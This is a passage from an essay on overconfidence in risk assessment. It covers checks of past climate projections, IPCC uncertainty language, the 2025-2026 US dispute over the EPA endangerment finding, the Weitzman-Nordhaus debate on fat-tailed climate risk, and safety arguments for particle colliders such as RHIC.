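The researchers defended the correction on the blog RealClimate (2019) by pointing out that emissions depend on how societies behave. Some early modellers assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, which it didn't, so their projections would have been wrong even with perfect physics. The correction also exposed errors in some of the early work, which it wouldn't have done if it were designed only to make old models look good. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time it takes the oceans to warm, so they projected too much warming per unit of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so they had too little forcing. These errors partly cancelled, and the projected temperatures came out about right.

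Emissions forecasts matter when deciding how far to trust a warning, because a government that wanted to know in 1988 how hot the world would be in 2017 needed a good guess about emissions too. That year James Hansen of NASA presented three scenarios and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated the later warming by about 54%. Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the error to forcing, which rose 27% faster in scenario B than in their average estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so on a rough calculation the warming per unit of forcing was still about a fifth too high. That excess is within the margin of error, and some of it arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere while the records use water temperatures at sea, which makes modelled trends about 7% higher. Even so, the error in forecasting emissions doesn't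 explain the whole overestimate.

The rise from 10 to 14 also makes the improvement look bigger than it was. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 both with and without the correction, because the gains for projections like Hansen's offset the losses for the early ones. The corrected measure also often has wider margins of error, which makes it easier for projections to pass.

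The uncorrected count is a little harsh, though, because three of the seven misses are Hansen's scenarios A, B and C. He meant A and C as extremes on either side of B, so all three could hardly have come true.

On temperature alone, all 17 projections did better than a prediction of no warming, including the least successful, which had a skill score of 0.19. Predicting no change was reasonable in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Inhofe's position did badly on this test, and the scientists he called arrogant did fairly well. Hausfather and colleagues tested only projections of average temperature, not of sea level, storms or economic damage.

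### What the IPCC means by "very likely"

The IPCC asks its authors to express uncertainty in two ways. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. *Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
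| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Someone who has tested a die can be very confident that the chance of a six is one in six, but someone who gives the same odds for a war might have very little confidence in the number. Stating the probability separately from the confidence in it is a practical answer to Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

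Curry and Webster criticized the IPCC's 2007 statement that greenhouse gases were "very likely" responsible for most of the warming since the mid-20th century. In a reply to a critic, posted on Curry's blog (Curry 2011, *Uncertainty Monster paper in press*), they said the IPCC's authors had listed many uncertainties and then reached "very likely" by expert judgment and consensus, without showing how they got from the uncertainties to that conclusion. They thought a rigorous assessment would have run each model with different estimates of the sun's output and of aerosols, the airborne particles that mostly cool the planet.

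Curry and Webster's best evidence came from two versions of one American climate model. The version that the IPCC used in 2007 reproduced 20th-century temperatures very well. Its successor was a better model with better input data, but it warmed too fast after 1970 and was 0.4°C too hot by 2005. They argued that the older version matched well because modellers had tuned it to the 20th-century record and had been free to choose its input data. If so, the match was much less impressive than it looked. Hausfather and colleagues accept the general point about tuning, which is one reason they tested projections only against the years after publication.

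Scientists at RealClimate (2012) replied that the 2007 statement rested on much more than a match with surface temperatures. The IPCC had also considered the warming of the lower atmosphere and oceans, the difference between land and sea, and the cooling of the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Stratospheric cooling is especially useful for identifying the cause, because a brighter sun should have warmed that layer, while more carbon dioxide should cool it.

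The IPCC has since become more confident. It raised "very likely" to "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 its best estimate was that people had caused about 1.1°C of warming since the late 19th century, practically all the warming observed. If that is right, a 90% probability that greenhouse gases had caused *most* of the recent warming was not overconfident. But the IPCC was assessing its own earlier conclusion, and a correct answer doesn't show that the method was transparent. Curry and Webster seem to have been right about the method, though it doesn't seem to have mattered much to the conclusion, as they thought it did.

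Another way to look for overprecision is to compare a stated range with later evidence. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel took results from two modelling groups, about 2°C and about 4°C, and added half a degree on either side.

| Assessment | Range for doubled CO₂ | Best estimate |
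|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Near 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The IPCC called the last three ranges "likely", meaning it allowed up to a one in three chance that the true figure was outside them. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range again and gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. Both decisions suggest that it was not trying to sound certain. The range narrowed only in 2021, when the IPCC combined evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation.

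Nobody can check these ranges against the actual warming yet, since carbon dioxide hasn't doubled and the full response would take centuries. But the latest range lies comfortably inside Charney's, so there is no sign that his was too narrow. The IPCC's wider "very likely" range is 2–5°C, and economists disagree about how much weight to give the small chance of warming above that.

### Errors in both directions

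Good average results can hide a tendency to err in one direction. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013, in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, that climate scientists tend to understate the effects of warming. They reviewed comparisons of earlier predictions with later observations and concluded that the IPCC's physical scientists had underpredicted several important effects. They blamed the values of science. In their view, scientists prize restraint and scepticism and worry about looking emotional, so they hold alarming results to a higher standard than reassuring ones.

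In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it didn't think anyone understood this well enough to model. The IPCC said so in its report, but 59 centimetres still looked like an upper limit. In 2013 it included an estimate for ice flow, and its range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres. The scientists behind the 2007 range were trying to be careful, but leaving out what they couldn't quantify was much like assuming it would be zero, which made the range too narrow for someone building a sea wall.

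Brysse and colleagues' claim that climate scientists tend to underpredict probably goes too far if it is meant to cover all of climate science. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate average temperature, the quantity with the best record. Underpredictions are also easier to find if one starts from effects that became famous for being worse than expected.

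Other well-known errors overstated the danger. The impacts volume of the IPCC's 2007 report gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Some of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and couldn't melt nearly that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but it stayed in. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

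The mistake was a bad one because it attached the likelihood term "very high" to a figure from a magazine, without any basis. A fixed vocabulary for likelihood doesn't prevent this kind of misuse. The mistake appeared in a single paragraph of a very long report, and the summary for policymakers didn't repeat it. It is evidence of careless reviewing, but weak evidence about the IPCC's projections in general.

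The misuse of a scenario called RCP8.5 had wider effects. Researchers needed a standard set of emissions paths to compare their models, and RCP8.5 was the highest, with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the "high-emissions extreme" of the set. Yet many scientists called it "business as usual" and presented its results as the outcome without new policies. According to Asterisk, the scenario assumes a sixfold increase in coal use per person by 2100, while forecasters now expect world coal consumption to slow or decline.

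Running a model on an extreme scenario is sensible because it makes the effects easier to see, and planners should know how bad things could get. The mistake was to treat a bad case as the expected one. Correcting for emissions can show that such a study got the physics right, but it doesn't help a reader who took the study as a forecast. Climate scientists were among those who objected. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that calling the scenario "business as usual" was misleading.

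The Asterisk essay complains more broadly that climate advocates used to treat uncertainty as the reason to act but have since replaced it with false certainty. It cites a 2018 Guardian headline about having 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe". The criticism is fair, because the IPCC had said that about 12 years remained to keep warming to 1.5°C, which is a target diplomats chose, not a known threshold of catastrophe.

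Its complaint about studies of single weather events is less convincing. It objects that researchers said climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely, when the heat wave was only about one degree hotter as a result. Both figures can be correct. Suppose the hottest day of the year varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and a dangerous day is 2.4°C above the old average. On a bell curve, the chance of reaching that temperature in a given year is about 1 in 740. If the average rises by one degree, the chance becomes about 1 in 25, which is about 30 times as high. A headline that gives only one of the figures may mislead people, but "30 times more likely" isn't an exaggeration if the danger begins at a fixed temperature.

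The essay also goes too far when it says the IPCC found no major shift in hurricanes worldwide. In 2021 the IPCC judged it likely that major storms had become a larger share of tropical cyclones over the previous four decades.

### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

The charge of overconfidence recently became part of a legal argument in the United States. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a pollutant from vehicles once the agency finds that the pollutant contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*). This standard is precautionary because it requires a reasonable expectation of harm, not proof. In 2009 the EPA made such an "endangerment finding" for carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases.

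The EPA did so after losing *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency couldn't decline to regulate merely by pointing to uncertainty about climate change. The uncertainty would have to be so profound that the agency could form no reasoned judgment. The ruling is close to Daniel Steel's reading of the weak precautionary principle as a limit on the reasons a regulator may give for doing nothing, and it shows that a weak version of the principle can have large consequences.

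Early in 2025 the Energy Department recruited five outside scientists, including Curry, to write a critical review of mainstream climate science. In the review, published that July, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also wrote that climate models offer little guidance on how sensitive the climate is, because the models' estimates of warming from doubled carbon dioxide run from 1.8°C to 5.7°C. The models do differ that much, but the IPCC based its 2021 range on other evidence.

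The EPA used the review in August 2025 when it proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency made several legal arguments and also argued that the science was too uncertain to support the finding.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine answered in September with *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). Shirley Tilghman, who chaired the committee, said that the 2009 finding was accurate at the time and "is now even stronger", according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The two groups were partly answering different questions. Someone can think that economists exaggerate the damage from warming and still expect it to endanger people, and the Clean Air Act requires only an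 expectation of danger. To defeat the finding on scientific grounds, the Energy Department's group had to do much more than show that its opponents were somewhat overconfident.

Two environmental groups sued over how the Energy Department set up its panel, and on January 30, 2026 a federal district court ruled that the department had broken the law requiring open meetings, open records and balanced membership. The court did not rule on the science.

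The EPA published its final repeal on February 18 without the scientific argument. *19 Years Ago, the Supreme Court Told EPA It Could Regulate Climate* (WTTW News, 2026) explains that the repeal relied instead on claims about the agency's jurisdiction. The EPA says that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. *Burning Down the House (and Planet)* (Arroyo, 2026), a hostile account, says the agency dropped the scientific argument because the Energy Department's report was legally vulnerable. Whatever the motive, the repeal doesn't depend on showing that climate scientists are overconfident.

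The claim that vehicle emissions are too small to matter raises the problem Thoma described, in which a risk builds up from contributions that are each too small to trigger a precaution. Almost any single source of greenhouse gases looks negligible beside the world total. If regulators may ignore each source for that reason, they can end up ignoring all of them.

States, cities, health organisations and a group of young people have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. On October 5, 2026, a panel of that court refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). Meanwhile, the EPA has proposed extending the same reasoning to power plants (Mondaq, 2026, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*). If the courts accept that the agency has no authority over greenhouse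 gases, the Harvard programme expects that future administrations won't be able to regulate them under the Clean Air Act, even with better evidence of danger.

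## How much weight to give unlikely extreme warming

In 2021 the IPCC judged it "very likely" that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2–5°C of warming, which leaves up to a 10% chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a small chance of extreme warming could matter more to climate policy than anything else in the calculation. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that this is true only under limited conditions.

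Both economists reason from expected value, but they disagree about whether expected value alone can justify almost unlimited precaution when people know little about the worst cases. Their dispute doesn't depend on maximin or on Gardiner's conditions for using it.

### How a tail gets fat

A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. More exactly, the probability of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than exponentially as the level rises. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. He made them agree at 3°C and 4.5°C.

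| Sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto curve) | Thin tail (normal curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

Someone who knew only the first two rows couldn't tell which curve was right, but 10°C of warming is about 20,000 times as likely under the fat-tailed curve as under the other.

Climate feedbacks give a physical reason to suspect a fat tail. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour raise this to 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* is their combined strength, so when *g* is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the predicted warming. Weitzman used an estimate that greenhouse gas released by warming soils and permafrost would add 0.067 to *g*. This would raise a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but one of 10°C to 22.6°C.

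He also averaged the upper limits from 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007 and got a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C. After allowing for the extra releases, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that averaging the studies' upper limits gives vague studies far too much influence. Combining the evidence from a precise study and a vague one should give an answer close to the precise one. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the studies used different models, so one can't pool their results like repeated measurements. Nordhaus seems to have been closer to the truth about the 7°C figure, given the IPCC's later range. But that range does little to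 establish the shape of the curve above 5°C, which is what matters for Weitzman's argument.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is about how much people should pay now to be better off in an uncertain future. Let *C* be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's consumption, and let *y* be the logarithm of *C*. The derivation has four steps.

1. **People don't know how widely outcomes vary.** Suppose *y* follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and an unknown spread *s*. The unknown spread stands in for climate sensitivity, because a more sensitive climate stretches the range of outcomes.
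2. **Limited data leave a fat tail.** People estimate *s* from *n* observations, such as scientific studies. They can't rule out a larger *s* than the data suggest, so they have to average over many bell curves, including some very wide ones. The result is Student's *t* distribution, with a density proportional to [1 + (*y* − μ)²/(*nv*)]^(−(*n* + *k*)/2), where *v* is the variance in the data and *k* represents prior knowledge. Far from the mean it falls like 1/|*y*|^(*n* + *k*), much more slowly than any single bell curve.
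3. **Extra consumption is worth more to poorer people.** Weitzman uses the standard formula *U*(*C*) = *C*^(1 − η)/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. The value of a little more consumption is then 1/*C*^η, or *e*^(−η*y*). If η is 2, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth values an extra unit 100 times as much.
4. **The expected value of extra consumption has no limit.** To find it, multiply *e*^(−η*y*) by the density of *y* and add up the results over all values of *y*. As *y* falls, the first term grows exponentially and the second shrinks only like a power of *y*, so the product eventually grows without limit and so does the sum.

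Ignoring any discount for time, the sum in step 4 is the amount of today's consumption worth giving up for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. If people knew *s*, the sum would be *e*^(−ημ + η²*s*²/2), which is finite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the sum finite.

However, the infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption falls almost to zero. If η = 2 and *n* + *k* = 10, and we ignore the constants, the product in step 4 is about 0.05 when *y* is −10 and about 23,000 when *y* is −20. But consumption at *y* = −20 is about two billionths of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far.

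### Following the tail further out

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simpler model to show how the sum grows. If temperature rises by *T* degrees, consumption falls to 1/(1 + *T*) of its present level. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 + *T*)² times as much as it is today. The paper compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of *T*, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming.

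The sum up to temperature *T* is 2[(1 + *T*)^(2/3) − 1] with the fat-tailed distribution, while with the thin-tailed one it approaches 13 as *T* rises.

| Add up outcomes as far as | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| 20°C | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| 100°C | 41.4 | 13.0 |
| 1,000°C | 198.1 | 13.0 |

An economist using the thin-tailed distribution can leave warming above 20°C out of the sum with almost no effect on the total, but with the fat-tailed distribution, any cutoff could leave out much of it. Pindyck says that an infinite sum, taken literally, means society should give up nearly all its income to limit warming even slightly. He doesn't think this is credible, and neither did Weitzman.

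### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus showed that a fat tail alone does not make the sum infinite. In Pindyck's example, the probability of exceeding *T* falls like 1/(1 + *T*)^(4/3). The sum is infinite because the exponent, 4/3, is smaller than η. If the exponent were 3, the tail would still be fat, but the sum would equal 3.

Weitzman's theorem holds for any positive η because the distribution of the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail. In his simplest model, each extra degree of warming reduces consumption by the same percentage, so consumption falls exponentially as temperature rises. In Pindyck's model, it falls more slowly. The theorem therefore depends on an assumption about economic damage at temperatures that no economy has experienced.

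Damage is much milder in Nordhaus's own model, DICE. Weitzman points out that 10°C of warming would reduce output by only 19% in the model. If that loss built up over two centuries, it would be equivalent to annual growth of 1.9% instead of 2%. This looks too small for a change that would make the Earth about as warm as it was more than 30 million years ago. Weitzman admits that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. But the exponential formula Weitzman preferred in 2009, with the same constant, gives a loss of only 21% at 10°C. The formulas differ more at 30°C, where the loss is 68% with Nordhaus's and 88% with Weitzman's. Anyone who thinks 10°C would be catastrophic has to reject estimates of damage at low temperatures as a guide, whichever formula they use.

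To estimate how fat the tail of economic losses might be, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including those caused by wars and revolutions. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods. From these data and a second set, he estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require η, the measure of risk aversion, to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

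Nordhaus seems to have applied his rule to the wrong exponent. The rule, that η must exceed the exponent plus one, is correct for the exponent of the density near zero consumption. But he measured the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is one higher, so the threshold for an exponent of 3 should be 3. His conclusion still holds if η is 2. If η is 3, which Pindyck considers well within the consensus range, the lowest estimates would make the sum infinite. Also, a poor country that can trade with richer ones and get aid from them may be a bad guide to a disaster that affects everybody.

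Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice cores show that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over 400,000 years. Since each affects the other, attributing the whole relationship to carbon dioxide should overstate its effect. This gave him an upper limit of about 12°C. A limit on temperature would remove the infinity in Pindyck's example. Weitzman replied that even if temperature has a limit, the harm from reaching it might still be enormous, and that nobody knows how large it would be.

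### Unlimited spending on remote dangers

The standard utility formula has another odd consequence, because it makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Nordhaus gave the example of a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. According to the formula, society should pay however small the probability of impact is, even one in 10^1,000,000. He thought that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible disasters.

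This is close to Munthe's complaint that existential risks are black holes for resources. Weitzman answered that only half a dozen or so dangers seemed comparable to climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He added that each might deserve its own analysis, and that having several serious dangers is no reason to ignore one of them. That is a good answer if we can say which dangers are serious. But if zero consumption were infinitely bad, any danger with a probability above zero of causing it would belong on the list, so his short list already assumes that very small probabilities don't count.

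Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect what a government does, however terrible they would be. Similarly, a government that knows the expected loss from climate change is huge still doesn't know how much of that loss a carbon tax would prevent.

### Choosing a limit to the loss

Pindyck suggests replacing the infinity with a very large number, based on what people would pay to avoid death. Weitzman had already done something similar in his original paper by setting a minimum level of consumption, called *D* for "death". He derived *D* from a number λ, which represents how much more consumption people would need in order to accept a higher risk of death. If λ is 100, they would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death in return for about 1% more consumption, and if it is 1,000, they would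 want about 10% more.

When η is 2, *D* is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman thought λ was about 100 for an individual life, and presumably much higher for civilisation. Under the theorem, the value of extra future consumption increases without limit as λ does, but it is finite for any particular λ.

Weitzman's main answer to his critics is that a finite number can still be very large, and that its size depends on choices nobody knows how to make. He gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If λ is 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to eliminate that risk. For any probability *q*, his formulas give a share of *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ).

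| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

These figures are the most that people should pay to remove the danger completely, and a policy that removed a tenth of it would be worth less. Even so, a tenfold disagreement about either number can mean the difference between spending an ordinary environmental budget and spending a third of everything people consume. Such disagreement is not unusual here, and Weitzman himself hoped to estimate λ to no better than a factor of ten.

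The choice of limit can reverse the comparison between fat and thin tails. If the value of an extra unit in Pindyck's example stops rising once warming reaches 5°C, the sum is 7.9 with the fat tail and 10.4 with the thin one, so the thin-tailed distribution justifies more precaution. If the value stops rising at 20°C, the sums are 20.8 and 13.0. Pindyck therefore thinks the limit on losses deserves as much attention as the shape of the probability curve.

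Weitzman argued for leaning towards caution anyway. If a policymaker thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely to be right, she should give more weight to the policy the fat-tailed model recommends, because being wrong about the fat tail would do much more harm. He compares her to a homeowner who gets conflicting advice from two experts about fire insurance. A low probability is not a reason to go without insurance either. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, would count as "extremely unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary.

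The insurance argument is convincing only when the possible loss has a sensible limit. Without one, even a one-in-a-million chance that the fat-tailed model is right would be enough on its own to justify precaution, which is too strong a conclusion.

*High Impact, Low Probability* (Dietz 2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a combined model of the climate and the economy. The model's welfare estimates depended strongly on the extreme cases, but under some plausible assumptions the weight given to future people's welfare still mattered. This conclusion is more moderate than Weitzman's suggestion that uncertainty about catastrophe could outweigh the whole debate about discounting the future.

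### Waiting to learn

Critics of the theorem, including Nordhaus, replied that governments could wait, learn how sensitive the climate is, and change course if the news is bad.

Arrow and Fisher's point about the value of keeping a choice open could count for or against waiting, because emissions and emissions cuts are both hard to undo. Pindyck observes that money spent on insulating homes or making cars more efficient cannot be recovered, and that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite implications for policy.

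An invented example shows when the prospect of learning favours acting early. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the climate is so sensitive that unchecked emissions would cause a disaster costing 1,000. To prevent it, a government must cut emissions both this decade, at a cost of 15, and afterwards, at a cost of 45. If nobody will ever find out how sensitive the climate is, the government would spend 60 to prevent expected damage of only 50, so it should do nothing.

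Now suppose that scientists will know the answer in ten years. The government can cut emissions for a decade and continue only if the danger is real. The expected cost is 15 plus 5% of 45, or about 17, which is much less than 50. The prospect of learning makes the early cuts worthwhile, because they keep open the option of preventing the disaster.

The answer changes if the government has to commit all 60 at the start, since it then can't save money by stopping. It also changes if a crash programme could still work later. Suppose one launched in ten years would cost 200, including any damage it failed to prevent. The government would have a 5% chance of needing it, so the expected cost of waiting would be 10. Waiting is better than starting now if the programme costs less than about 345.

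Weitzman doubted that acting late could prevent extreme warming. He cited estimates that about 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains there after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years. In 2009 nobody had a workable way to remove it on a large scale. A more sensitive climate also takes longer to reach any given fraction of its final warming, so the worst cases could be slow to become apparent. He called for research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth as an emergency measure, but warned that this had serious risks.

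He admitted that early investment in clean energy might prove partly unnecessary, and that no cost-benefit analysis had properly dealt with learning. His figures on carbon dioxide are good evidence against simply waiting, but they are stronger evidence for measures that a government can later relax, such as a carbon tax, than for immediate heavy spending on equipment it might not need.

### How much the two economists agreed on

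Nordhaus found no evidence that climate change meets the conditions for the theorem, but he conceded that extreme events are sometimes of the greatest importance. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), he concluded that no universal rule determines when economists should use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman didn't want to abandon cost-benefit analysis either, but he wanted economists to try many assumptions about extreme temperatures and tell policymakers how much the answers varied.

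They continued to disagree about who has to justify their assumptions. Weitzman put the burden on anyone who calculates the costs of climate change without considering the tail, and he warned of "possible overconfidence" in estimates that rest on subjective judgements about extreme events. He was in effect accusing people who recommend gradual action of overprecision, which is fair when they present a single best policy. But the charge applies equally to anyone who picks λ = 10,000 and concludes that the world should spend nearly everything it has. Deep uncertainty about a catastrophe can make precaution worth more, and in Weitzman's model it does, but whether it is worth 5% of consumption or 83% depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

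## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Physicists have several times had to judge whether their own work could destroy the world. They concluded that it couldn't, but critics thought they were overconfident about particle colliders.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, some scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion makes the surrounding air so hot that nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release more energy. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

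In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that hot air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions produced it. This held even though they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The margin became small at the highest temperatures, but only bombs much bigger than any then under consideration could make enough air that hot. They still thought that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable". The report appeared a year after the first nuclear test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

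The report gives no probability of disaster. Yet in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck quoted Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the report that would produce such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton's figure suggested a real chance of disaster despite the report's convincing argument.

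In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood again ruled out a runaway reaction in the air and calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times its current concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

### Three ways to lose a planet

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. People worried about three things:

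- **Black holes.** A collision might squeeze matter so tightly that it formed a tiny black hole, which would then swallow the Earth.
- **Strangelets.** These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them, one after another, until the whole planet was strange matter.
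- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of lower-energy space that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.

The physicist Frank Wilczek accidentally helped start the controversy. In a reply to a letter in *Scientific American*, he dismissed the risk from black holes and called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", prompting a flood of press questions. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

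In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics ruled out all three. Gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. For a strangelet disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small pieces of it would have to last long enough to do harm, those pieces would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel considered each of these conditions unlikely.

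The panel also used evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles that travel through space. About 10^47 cosmic-ray collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. The panel reasoned that if none of the natural collisions triggered vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would is at most about 2 in 10^36.

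The evidence on strangelets was weaker. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet from a cosmic-ray impact would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, while one from a collider could be almost stationary. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, addressed this by considering collisions in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars limits how many of these strangelets there can be. However, a strangelet that lasted long enough to destroy the Earth might still decay before it reached a star.

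### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent objected to what the physicists considered a reassuring number, but he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. The figures below are upper limits on the chance of disaster over ten years of operation, multiplied by a world population of six billion.

| Upper limit from | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
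| CERN physicists, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But that calculation gives the expected number of deaths, and someone who rejects it needs another way to account for the size of the disaster.

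Some of the reassurances were wrong. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel wrote that the CERN limit of 2 in 100 million was 100 million times lower than safety required. That would make the required limit a probability of 2, but no probability can be higher than 1. The panel also wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000, its most cautious figure at the time, left "a comfortable margin of error".

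Kent later guessed how the panel had made this mistake. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon had been exposed to about 10,000 times as much danger as RHIC would create. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have encountered about 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, the Moon should have encountered about one, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−1), or about 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very little evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

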